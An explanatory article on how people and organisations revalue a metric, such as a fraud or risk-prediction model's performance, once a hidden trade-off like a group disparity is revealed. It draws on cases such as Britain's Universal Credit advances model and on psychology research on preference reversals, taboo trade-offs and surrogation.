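# How people revalue a metric when its hidden trade-off is revealed

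## What it means to revalue a metric

Organisations use metrics to guide their decisions, such as a lender's default rate or the amount of fraud a benefits office catches, and many now use algorithms to improve them. Sometimes a researcher, a regulator or the organisation's own staff then find that the improvement made something else people care about worse. People revalue a metric when they respond to such a discovery by ranking their options differently or giving the organisation something else to aim for.

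In 2025, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found a hidden trade-off in a model it uses to detect fraud. People who newly claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk and refers those with high scores to an official, who reviews the evidence and decides. The model works as a fraud control, finding fraud risk about three times as well as random selection would. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment, shows that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet officials rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The department took this as a warning sign. Claimants in some age groups were also more likely to be checked than those aged 35 to 44, though checks on them were less likely to find fraud.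 The department kept the model, a decision it called "reasonable and proportionate", and promised to retrain it.

An outsider cannot tell from that decision how much the officials cared about the gaps. They may have cared little, or they may have cared a good deal but thought the harm was small, since flagged requests that officials later approved took a median of one day longer to pay.

A metric is a number that an organisation or algorithm tries to raise or lower as a stand-in for a goal. In the benefits case, it is the fraud that the model finds. A hidden trade-off is a loss on another valued outcome that comes with improving the metric, unknown to the decision maker, such as needless checks that fall mostly on one age group. Exposure is the moment when the decision maker learns of the trade-off, or the treatment that reveals it in an experiment. Revaluation is a change after exposure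 in how a person ranks options or in what the organisation optimises. By that definition, the Universal Credit decision was barely a revaluation, because the department kept looking for the same fraud with the same kind of model.

### Errors, gaps and the frontier

Most of the evidence on revaluation comes from algorithms that sort people, and a few terms describe their errors. Courts in the United States use tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) rebuilt one of these tools from court records to show lay people its trade-offs. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. A false positive is a defendant who is predicted to reoffend but does not, an error that can put a harmless person in jail. A false negative is a defendant who is predicted not to reoffend but does.

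Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a tool that predicts crime, because two equally accurate tools can make different errors. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 60 will stay out of trouble and 40 will not. One tool wrongly flags 12 of the 60 and misses 10 of the 40, so it is right about 78 defendants, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 25%. Another tool wrongly flags 2 and misses 20, so it is also right about 78. A judge who worries more about jailing harmless defendants would prefer the second tool, while one who worries more about new crimes would prefer the first. Often the same tool can produce both patterns, because it outputs a probability and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a defendant is flagged. Raising the cut-off spares more harmless defendants but misses more future offenders.

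A disparity is a difference between groups in error rates, approvals or other outcomes. Yu and colleagues measured the disparity between Black and White defendants as the difference in the number of false positives or the difference in the number of false negatives, whichever was larger. They counted people instead of comparing rates because counts are easier to explain to non-experts.

However, a disparity is not always a loss, and closing one can do harm. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening, where patients tend to benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. If doctors screen everyone above that threshold, they miss 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Doctors could bring both figures to 0.7% by lowering the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and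 raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients. But they would then test White patients who don't benefit and fail to test Asian patients who would.

The same data contain the reverse trade-off, in which a rule that looks fair leads to worse health. A blind algorithm does not receive protected traits such as race or gender. A blind version of the diabetes model underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would go without a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get one whose burdens outweigh its benefits. Someone who chose the blind model for fairness could find these figures as unwelcome as a lender would find a racial gap in approvals.

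When two outcomes conflict, the Pareto frontier is the set of options where no one can improve one outcome without worsening the other. Yu and colleagues generated a family of models along this frontier for their court data. Moving along it from a disparity of 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three more errors for each unit of disparity removed. If a model falls short of the frontier, a better model can improve both outcomes. The Department for Work and Pensions expects retraining to both make its fraud model more effective and shrink its disparities. If that works, the old model fell short of the frontier, and the department didn't have to give up effectiveness to reduce the disparities.

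Someone has to choose a point on the frontier, and the mathematics doesn't determine which. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a budget of $10,000 for free rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average and so cost more to transport. Spending the money to maximize appearances gets 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides gets 710 more people to court. The more even split therefore means 20 more missed appearances, each of which can end in an arrest. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% took the option with the fewest people in jail. The most common choice matched the make-up of the population, and many respondents wanted to go further. All of them saw the same graph, so ignorance of the trade-off is a poor explanation for their wide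 disagreement.

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) shows how the frontier's shape also changes with the definition of fairness, the measure of the decision maker's gain, and the kinds of decision rule considered. In that paper's example, under a Rawlsian notion of fairness (one that looks to the worst-off group), rules that differ by group leave the decision maker with about 98% of the best attainable result. Under an egalitarian notion, rules that leave part of the decision to chance give more fairness than fixed cut-offs for the same benefit to the decision maker. So a person who learns that fairness lowers accuracy by ten points has learned the trade-off only for the options considered, and may be right to ask for more options before revaluing anything.

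### Belief change and weight change

A person who changes her choice after the trade-off is exposed has either learned something about the options or come to care about different things. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first doxastic preference change, which comes from a change in beliefs, and the second valuational change, which comes from a change in basic evaluations. In its example of doxastic change, someone prefers toothpaste with fluoride because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference, although she wants healthy teeth as much as ever.

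For metrics, the corresponding terms are belief change, a revaluation that comes from new facts while the weights on outcomes stay the same, and weight change, a revaluation in which the importance given to an outcome itself changes. An invented lender shows the difference. Model A makes the right decision on 90 loans in 100, and its approval rates for two groups of applicants lie 20 percentage points apart. Model B is right 87 times in 100 and has a gap of 5 points. The person who has to choose gives each model a score:

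score = accuracy − *w* × gap

Here *w* is the weight on the gap. It is also the exchange rate between accuracy and the gap. Someone with a *w* of 0.3 would give up 0.3 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point.

A person who doesn't know about the gaps compares 90 with 87 and chooses model A, whatever her *w* is. Then a colleague shows her the approval figures.

| Who is choosing | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
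|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the gaps, any *w* | 90 | 87 | A |
| Knows the gaps, *w* = 0.1 | 88 | 86.5 | A |
| Knows the gaps, *w* = 0.2 | 86 | 86 | either |
| Knows the gaps, *w* = 0.3 | 84 | 85.5 | B |

The break-even weight is the weight at which both models score the same. Setting 90 − 20*w* equal to 87 − 5*w* gives 15*w* = 3, so *w* = 0.2. More generally, it is the accuracy lost by switching models (here, 3 points) divided by the reduction in the gap (here, 15 points).

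The person with a weight of 0.3 switches to B and the person with a weight of 0.1 stays with A, and neither has changed her weight. The switch is purely a result of belief change. An example of weight change would be if the person with a weight of 0.1 stayed with A, then spent a week talking to applicants the model had rejected, and her weight rose to 0.3. She would now switch to B, even though the numbers she had been given were the same as before. In practice, one experience can change both beliefs and weights. People who read a newspaper story about a rejected family learn the size of the gap and may also come to care more about gaps.

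People also rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose someone with a weight of 0.3 had guessed that model A's gap was 10 points and B's was 5. She would have scored them at 87 and 85.5 and picked A. When she learns that A's gap is really 20, she switches to B. A colleague with the same weight who had guessed 20 all along was already using B and changes nothing, because she learned nothing new. People change their choice because the revealed gap differs from their guess, so researchers who don't record the guess can't tell how much participants learned.

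A switch shows only that the person's weight is now above 0.2. It may have been above 0.2 from the start, so the switch does not prove that the person's values changed. Economists face a general form of this problem, because observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations, as Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations*. They usually dealt with it by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so that choices reveal preferences alone, and Manski blamed that habit for a "crisis of credibility" in the field. The assumption is useless for hidden trade-offs, where the decision maker by definition had the facts wrong. Manski proposed asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with their choices.

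A refusal to switch proves just as little. The person who stays with model A at a weight of 0.1 has still taken the approval figures into account, since they cut A's lead over B from 3 points to 1.5. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a German survey experiment with 3,066 people, *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* They told some respondents that, in 63% of cases, studies find that information about inequality does not change average support for redistribution. The share who picked "no effect" as the typical result was 46% in the control group and 63% among those who had read the figure, and the difference was still there in a follow-up survey a few days later. Yet support for government information campaigns did not change, and neither did donations to a research group that studies inequality. Many respondents gave reasons that had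 little to do with effectiveness, and about 40% described information as essential to democracy. For people who want campaigns on those grounds, even accurate evidence that campaigns change few minds is mostly irrelevant.

The loan formula also leaves out attention. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) warn in *Information Experiments* that information can redirect attention as well as shift beliefs. A loan officer may have known about the approval gap for years but not had it in mind when she chose model A. A reminder would make her switch without teaching her anything, and perhaps without changing how much the gap matters to her on reflection. Experimenters can address this by giving both groups information on the same subject but with different figures, so that everyone has the gap in mind and only their beliefs differ. Participants may also switch because they sense that the researcher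 wants them to, which is neither belief change nor weight change.

The simplest way to detect a weight change is to ask people beforehand what they would do. If our loan officer says she would drop model A if its gap turned out to be 20 points, and drops it when she learns that it is, a change in belief is enough to explain her decision. If she said she would keep it and then drops it, her weight has probably changed, unless she answered the hypothetical question carelessly. Choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options whose attributes vary, can estimate her exchange rate before and after. Some economists would expect that rate to stay the same. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the idea, associated with the economist Gary Becker, that fixed and universal tastes underlie all behaviour, and compares models in which only information or beliefs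 change with a more general one in which desires can change too.

### What an organisation can do

Inferring an organisation's values from its behaviour is even harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the view that preferences are states of mind, institutions have none, although their behaviour can look like choice. A bank's decision on model A is made in a meeting of people who weigh the trade-off differently, some of whom may be thinking mainly about a regulator. It is safer to begin with what the organisation does. Broadly, it can keep the metric, adjust it, replace it, or abandon the system.

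Keeping the metric means continuing to use it as before, even though the trade-off is now known. The lender does this if it stays with model A, and the Department for Work and Pensions mostly did the same. Keeping the metric can be a considered decision by people whose weight is below the break-even point, or it can be inertia. Outsiders can't tell which unless the organisation publishes its reasons, as the department did.

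An organisation that adjusts the metric still pursues the old number but also takes the other outcome into account, for instance by moving a cut-off, capping the gap, or choosing model B. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that the city intended as a model of responsible design. The city revised the algorithm after tests showed biased results, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

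Replacing a metric means concluding that it measured the wrong thing. People often suspect the proxy label, which is the recorded quantity a model learns to predict in place of the thing that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that picked patients for extra care by their predicted costs. It found that predicting chronic illness instead raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. Replacing a metric can look like a change of values, but it may not change the weight people give to any goal. For example, a hospital that always wanted to help the sickest patients may replace cost only because it has learned that cost does not identify them.

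Amsterdam scrapped its Smart Check algorithm after a pilot with real welfare applications in which some biases remained, including one against women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund account, officials found that the system was "still not fair and effective". It may therefore have been disappointing at catching fraud too, in which case the city would have given up little by abandoning it. So the decision doesn't clearly show that the city put fairness above catching fraud.

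Whether abandonment makes sense also depends on the alternative. Suppose the invented lender could go back to human loan officers who are right 85 times in 100, with a gap of 2 points. Their score is 85 − 2*w*, which is higher than model B's only when *w* is above two thirds, more than three times the weight that justified leaving model A. This assumes the 2-point gap is accurate. If nobody has measured how the loan officers treat the two groups, going back to them may introduce another hidden trade-off.

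## What theories of choice predict when a cost is revealed

The formula for the invented lender, score = accuracy − *w* × gap, is a simple theory of choice in which each person gives the approval gap a fixed weight, *w*, and applies it to whatever figures she believes. Much of the psychological evidence on choice doesn't fit that assumption, and psychologists' alternative theories predict different responses to learning of a hidden trade-off.

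### Fixed weights, new facts

In standard economic theory, a revealed cost produces only belief change, and that assumption leads to fairly exact predictions.

Suppose the lender's staff all favour model A because they think the two models have equal gaps. They then learn that model B's gap is 5 points and model A's is larger. Model A is still 3 points more accurate, so an employee will switch to model B if *w* × (A's gap − 5) is more than 3. If the staff's weights range evenly from 0 to 1, 40% of them switch when A's gap is 10 points, 80% when it is 20, and 90% when it is 35. More people switch as A's gap grows, but the increase slows because fewer people are left to switch. It also shouldn't matter whether people see the models together or one at a time, or whether the lender asks them to choose a model or put a price on each.

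People often respond to size less than this theory predicts. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes a survey in which Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, people would pay only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, they are paying $25 for each reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the first case and $10 in the second. Extending a straight line through those two points implies that they would pay $90 for a device that does nothing. Diminishing value for each extra unit of safety could explain the result, but only if the value fell very steeply across risks that are all tiny. It seems more likely that respondents gave the numbers little attention.

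### Preferences made on the spot

Another tradition holds that people often have no ready-made weights and construct a preference when someone asks for one. Its founding evidence is a 1971 study of bets, in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* gives figures for a similar pair. A 29-in-36 chance of $2 received an average attractiveness rating of 13.2 and an average price of $1.25, while a 7-in-36 chance of $9 received an average rating of 7.5 and an average price of $2.11. The usual explanation is that people focus on the dollars when asked for a price and on the odds when asked how attractive a bet is.

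Slovic and colleagues (2007) describe an experiment in which researchers added a 29-in-36 chance of losing 5 cents to the $9 bet. Although this made the bet slightly worse, its average rating rose from 9.4 to 14.9 on a 20-point scale, and the share of students who chose it over a certain $2 rose from 33% to 61%. The researchers argue that $9 means little on its own but looks large beside 5 cents. Disclosing a very small cost could therefore make a metric more popular, because people then have something to compare its benefit with. If people gave benefits and costs fixed weights, this could happen only if they had feared a larger cost.

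*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) gives a more specific account. An attribute is easy to evaluate if people can judge a value without comparing it with another. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the dictionary that looked new or $20 for the torn one, according to Read the Sequences. Students who saw both offered $19 for the one that looked new and $27 for the torn one. The $4 difference among students who saw only one is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, but the reversal between the two conditions is much stronger evidence.

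Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Seeing both dictionaries gives students a basis for judging the number of entries, so it counts for more. Hsee found the same pattern in hiring. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to a programmer with high grades and little experience, and $26,800 to one with low grades and much more experience. Students who saw both offered the experienced candidate $33,200 and the one with high grades $31,200.

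If this explanation is right, telling people the usual range of an unfamiliar attribute should remove the reversal. Hsee tested that with two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. The measure of sound quality was total harmonic distortion, which few students understood. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average offers:

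| What students knew and saw | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, one player | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, both players | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |

A single sentence about the best and worst distortion on the market was enough to make students prefer the better sound in both conditions.

The same review includes an experiment on how much of this background people need, in which 294 students rated a university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Raising her score from 1,100 to 1,400 raised her average rating by 0.7 points out of 10 when students knew nothing about the exam. The increase was 2.3 points when they knew the average score and 5.3 when they knew the best and worst scores. If a lender tells its staff only that a model has a "gap of 20 points", they may therefore react little,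 even if they care a great deal about fairness, because few of them know what gap is normal.

However, evaluability can work in the opposite direction, because some disparities are easy to judge alone. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. They could get $600 while the neighbour got $800, or both could get $500. When people compared the two settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they judged each separately, 71% rated the equal one higher. An approval gap between racial groups may have a similar effect. The gap looks clearly bad by itself, while few people know whether 90% accuracy is good for a lending model. Someone might reject model A on seeing its gap, then accept it on learning that model B makes three more mistakes per hundred loans.

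Some of these results are compatible with fixed weights. A student who sees a second dictionary learns something about dictionaries, and readers learned a fact from the sentence about CD players. The neighbour study is harder to explain as belief change, because everyone in it already knew what $600 was worth and their preferences still reversed.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether joint or separate evaluation is more reliable. People who judge an option on its own can miss something important, while people who compare options side by side can give weight to a difference they would never notice once they were living with one of them.

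These effects have replicated fairly well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*, repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments. In one of the originals, people who saw a single serving would pay more for 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in a cup that wasn't full. In the replication, which had 403 participants, people who judged one option alone again valued the smaller one more in all three studies listed in the abstract of a 2025 SIPS talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*. One effect was less than half its original size, at 0.32 standard deviations instead of 0.74. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker, so the full reversal is less certain than the effect in separate judgements.

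Whether people choose or set prices matters too. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* found, in two experiments with bets like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic, that people who evaluated the bets separately preferred the riskier ones, both when choosing and when setting prices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* argues that context affects stated prices less than choices, because a question about money makes people think of market prices. If so, Hsee's experiments, which asked for prices, may understate how much the display would affect a choice between two models.

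### Stated importance that ignores the stakes

The lender could ask its staff how important a small approval gap is compared with accuracy, without showing them any models. A sensible answer depends on how much the gap varies across the available models. For someone with a *w* of 0.3, moving from the worst gap to the best is worth 4.5 points of accuracy if the gaps run from 5 to 20 points, but only 1.5 points if they run from 5 to 10. Decision analysts, who help organisations score options on several criteria, therefore want a criterion's weight to be proportional to its range.

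People don't adjust their weights nearly enough when an attribute's range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both of the methods they tested for obtaining weights. On their index, where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, the average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

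How much people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes depends heavily on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. By Baron's account, respondents considered jobs with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. When respondents rated importance, they gave vacation no more weight after its range doubled. In swing weighting, they compared the two ranges directly, for instance by judging the full difference in vacation to be a fifth as important as the full difference in salary. In direct trade-offs, they changed one of the salaries until the two ranges mattered equally. Monat gives Fischer's index values as 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for direct trade-offs. A later experiment, *An investigation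 of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing and trade-off weights more sensitive to range than direct ratings.

Adjusting weights too little for range can lead to a poor decision. In an example from Monat, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest equally between fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores the cheapest car 10 on price and the most expensive 0, the cheapest wins easily, although it is no better than either rival on anything else and much worse than the most expensive. Full adjustment makes the most expensive car win by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an index of 0.62, the level that Fischer's respondents reached with swing weights, the cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

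Monat attributes the problem to the analyst's scoring, not to people being confused about what they value. On this view, someone who gives price a weight of 0.7 is describing how much price matters in general, but the analyst scores a $200 difference as if it covered the whole scale. Monat recommends scoring options against the best and worst values the buyer can imagine. That defence is reasonable for the car buyer, but it also means that we can learn little from an importance rating about which trade-offs a person would accept.

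The size of a price also misleads people. They value their time more highly when buying something expensive, although the exchange rate between time and money should not depend on the purchase. In Tversky and Kahneman's well-known problem, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Baron found a similar effect with 53 people who traded travel time against price. Their answers implied that an hour was worth $16 to $40, depending on the question, when they were buying a CD player for about $100, and $29 to $76 when they were buying a television at three times the price.

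If lenders' staff behave like these respondents, they will rate the importance of fairness about the same whether the revealed gap is 2 points or 20. Unchanged ratings after the gap is revealed would then be poor evidence that nobody would switch models. More specific questions reduced this problem for Baron and Greene, who asked people to name two amounts, such as a tax increase and a loss of parkland, that they would find equally bad.

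### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Some people reject the idea of an exchange rate. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) write that people find it offensive to be asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country. They explain that prices are proper in relationships between buyers and sellers, but applying them to a friendship violates what friendship means. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues trace two closely related terms. Baron and Spranca call values "protected" if they resist trade-offs, particularly with economic values, and Tetlock and colleagues call values "sacred" if a community treats them as infinitely important.

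In the lender's formula, a protected value amounts to a weight so large that no gain in accuracy can make up for a gap. Someone who put such a weight on racial equality would reject model A as firmly at a gap of 2 points as at 20. Offering compensation could increase their resistance. Scientific American reports that people offered money to give up a sacred value react with anger and disgust and become less flexible in negotiations.

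*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiments most relevant to lending. In them, people committed to racial equality were the least likely to use statistics linked to race, and the angriest at those who did. Learning that a model relies on such statistics might be enough for these people to condemn it, before they hear how accurate it is.

Yet *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) concludes that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. For example, a bank that defends its approval gap by pointing to profits invites outrage because it sets money against equality. If the bank instead says that closing the gap would push more families into loans they can't repay, it sets one serious harm against another, and people may be willing to weigh the two.

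Some taboos may also rest on beliefs. Tetlock studied this with markets for organs and for adoption, which 90% of respondents opposed, according to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*. Evidence could undermine a person's reason for opposing organ markets if she expects them to exploit the poor, but not if she finds them repugnant whatever their effects. People with these different reasons may give the same survey answers until the researcher asks what would change their minds.

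Refusal can also depend on whether people see the options separately or together. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of harmful decisions when they judged each decision alone. When they judged two decisions side by side, the total harm mattered, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. So people who refuse to accept any approval gap might soften when they see the alternatives, as evaluability would predict. An experimenter who shows people a single biased model could mistake their first reaction for a protected value.

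### Measures mistaken for goals

All these accounts assume that a person can tell the metric from the goal. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler have studied managers who lose sight of the difference, a tendency called surrogation. For example, a company wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey, and its managers come to act as if the survey score were the goal.

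Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in a 2012 experiment that surrogation was weaker when managers' pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal instead of one. A plausible reason is that using several imperfect measures makes it obvious that none of them is the goal. In a second study, published in 2013, managers who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Both findings suggest that how people respond when a metric's hidden trade-off is revealed depends partly on how they worked with the metric beforehand.

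A manager who surrogates, treating a metric as if it were the goal it stands for, should respond weakly to a hidden trade-off because she sees no fault in a metric that is still improving. The clearest test is a case in which the metric fails to measure what it was chosen to measure, as cost did in the algorithm that picked patients for extra care. A manager who has come to think of expensive patients as the sick ones may keep defending cost after seeing the evidence, but so may a manager whose bonus depends on it. To separate surrogation from self-interest, researchers need to ask for judgements that don't affect pay.

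### Telling the accounts apart

An experiment that reveals only one cost can't do much to separate these accounts. Suppose half of the lender's staff abandon model A when they learn that its gap is 20 points. Their weights may be above the break-even point, the gap may look bad because they didn't see model B for comparison, or they may regard any racial gap as unacceptable. Researchers can learn more by varying the size of the gap and showing model B to only some of the staff.

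| Account | Expected response to exposure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, updated beliefs | More people switch when the cost exceeds their guess by more | Small and large surprises have the same effect, or the display changes choices when beliefs are the same |
| Constructed preferences and evaluability | The response depends on the question and display; an unfamiliar cost matters more beside an alternative or benchmark | A comparison or benchmark makes no difference, even for an unfamiliar cost |
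| Range insensitivity | Ratings of importance barely change with the amount at stake | Ratings rise in proportion to the range |
| Protected values | People refuse or get angry whatever the amounts | People accept the trade-off once the cost is small enough or the benefit large enough |
| Surrogation | People who manage by the metric keep defending it | They revalue it as readily as outsiders who have the same facts |

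## Experiments that tell people about a side effect

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) describes an experiment that varied how Americans learned of a hidden trade-off in pretrial risk tools and how large the trade-off was. These tools estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Making them blind to race and gender can send more Black or female defendants to jail. Many people favor blinding, and many of them would regard this result as the opposite of its purpose.

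This can happen because the same record may indicate different levels of risk in different groups. Women reoffend less often than men, so a gender-blind tool can overestimate their risk. If police arrest Black people for minor violations that they would overlook in white people, a Black defendant's arrests reveal less about the danger he poses, and a race-blind tool can overestimate his risk too. The diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe made a similar error when it ignored race.

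### A short passage and a large shift

In July 2020, the researchers surveyed 1,009 US adults, a sample representative by sex, age and ethnicity. Half chose between a race-blind tool and a race-specific one, and the other half chose between a gender-blind tool and a gender-specific one. The researchers randomly varied what people learned before choosing. The 126 people in the control group, called "no context", learned nothing about the effects of blinding. The 120 people in the "general context" arm read an argument from unnamed experts. Those choosing on race read the point about arrests for minor violations, illustrated with a Black man who has three prior arrests, and those choosing on gender read the point about women's lower risk. Most of the remaining respondents, 613 people, were in the "specific context" arm and saw how many defendants each tool would release.

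In the control group, 90% preferred the race-blind tool to the race-specific one, and 76% strongly preferred it. A smaller share, 65%, preferred the gender-blind tool. Only about 60 people in this group answered for each trait, so these percentages are approximate.

The experts' argument made a large difference. The researchers scored answers from −3, a strong preference for the blind tool, to 3, a strong preference for the other tool. The control group's answers on race imply an average of about −2.2. Among people who had read the argument, the averages for race and gender were both close to 0 and no longer significantly different from it. The evidence that the argument changed people's preferences is much stronger for race (p < 0.001) than for gender (p = 0.048).

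The researchers then repeated the control and general-context arms with 209 people who had a computer science degree or were studying for one, and with 249 practising lawyers. Both samples started with views similar to the public's and shifted by a similar amount. This surprised the researchers, because lawyers have been among the strongest advocates of blinding on principle. But each sample was split into four groups of roughly 50 to 60 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between professions. The participants were also not accountable to a real court, unlike officials who choose such tools.

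### Changing the release rates

People in the specific-context arm saw a picture of 100 Black and 100 white defendants, or of 100 women and 100 men. The blind tool always released 50 from each group. The race-specific tool released 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of the Black defendants, depending on the version, and enough white defendants to bring the total to 100.

A simple formula shows what different kinds of people should do with these figures:

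advantage of the race-specific tool = *v* × (*r* − 50) − *k*

Here *r* is the number of Black defendants the tool releases, *v* is the value a person puts on each additional release, and *k* is the strength of her objection to using race, whatever the outcome. If she cares only about Black defendants' release rates, *k* is zero and she switches as soon as *r* passes 50. If *v* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, she switches when *r* passes 60. If her objection is absolute, *k* is so large that no release rate would change her mind.

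Support for the race-specific tool rose as it released more Black defendants, which suggests that many respondents' objections were not absolute. The same happened for gender. But no release rate, not even 70%, raised support for the race-specific tool as much as the experts' argument did, even though that argument contained no release rates. Nyarko and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that people found the experts' examples easier to relate to.

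Another possible explanation is the figures participants saw. In the specific-context arm, the blind tool releases exactly half of each group, while the race-specific tool creates a disparity, releasing only 30 white defendants when it releases 70 Black ones. In the experts' argument, by contrast, the blind tool discriminates. Someone who dislikes disparities therefore has a clear reason to give up blinding after reading the argument, but much less reason after seeing the figures.

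Respondents who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants gave almost the same answers as the control group. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people already assume that using race would hurt Black defendants, so these respondents learned nothing new. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask what people believed beforehand. Support for using race also had little room to fall, since 76% of the control group had already picked the answer most favourable to blinding.

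Beliefs about gender seem more mixed. Learning that the gender-specific tool would release fewer women changed respondents' answers somewhat. Of the respondents who preferred that tool when given no context, 55% gave as their reason that women are less likely to commit crimes, so they presumably expected it to help women.

### The closet consequentialists

After choosing a tool, respondents explained their choice in their own words. They then read two reasons for blinding and picked the one closer to their own view. The deontological reason, which treats an act as wrong in itself, was that it is wrong to categorise people by race and that a tool should treat them as individuals. The consequentialist reason, which judges an act by its results, was that using race could lead courts to detain more Black defendants.

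Hardly anyone mentioned outcomes for Black defendants in their own words, even after reading an argument about them. But when respondents had to pick from a list of reasons, 25% of the control group and 32% of everyone else picked the consequentialist reason. Nyarko and colleagues call these people "closet consequentialists". Without any context, they preferred the blind tools about as much as the self-identified deontologists did. After reading the experts' argument, they moved further than the deontologists towards the race- and gender-specific tools. The researchers attribute much of the overall shift to them.

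This analysis is weakened by its timing, because people picked a reason after reading the argument and choosing a tool. Someone the experts had just persuaded might pick the consequentialist reason because it fits her new choice better, which would make consequentialists look easier to persuade than they are. The researchers compared the 25% with the 32% and found no clear sign of this, but the comparison can't rule it out. The group of consequentialists is also small. If they made up about a third of the 120 people who read the argument, there were about 40 of them, divided between race and gender. The self-identified deontologists also became more favourable to race-specific tools, so the two groups differ only in degree.

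The written explanations suggest that accuracy may have mattered as much as jail rates. Many people who preferred the race-specific tool wrote that it would make better predictions. The experts argued both that blinding makes the tool less accurate and that it hurts Black defendants, so the experiment can't show which claim changed readers' minds.

### Is the preference for blinding absolute?

The average score on race rose by about two points after the experts' argument. Nobody can move more than six points on this scale, so the argument must have changed the answers of at least about a third of respondents. The other two thirds may not have moved at all. Nyarko and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is "no widely shared assumption" that using protected traits is immoral, since many of their respondents may hold that view.

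Those who did change their minds may still hold an absolute value, but a different one. The experts end their argument by saying that the blind tool discriminates by race. A person who refuses to tolerate discrimination, whatever the benefit, could therefore switch tools without making a taboo trade-off, because she would be changing her belief about which tool discriminates and not how much she values equality.

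The argument also combines facts about policing, a moral verdict on the blind tool, and the news that experts favour using race, any of which could persuade people. It includes no reply from an opposing expert. Respondents may have deferred to the experts, or guessed that the researchers wanted them to agree. Nyarko and colleagues chose this format because people often meet such arguments in the media, where facts and expert opinion appear together. This makes the result more realistic, but harder to attribute to new facts.

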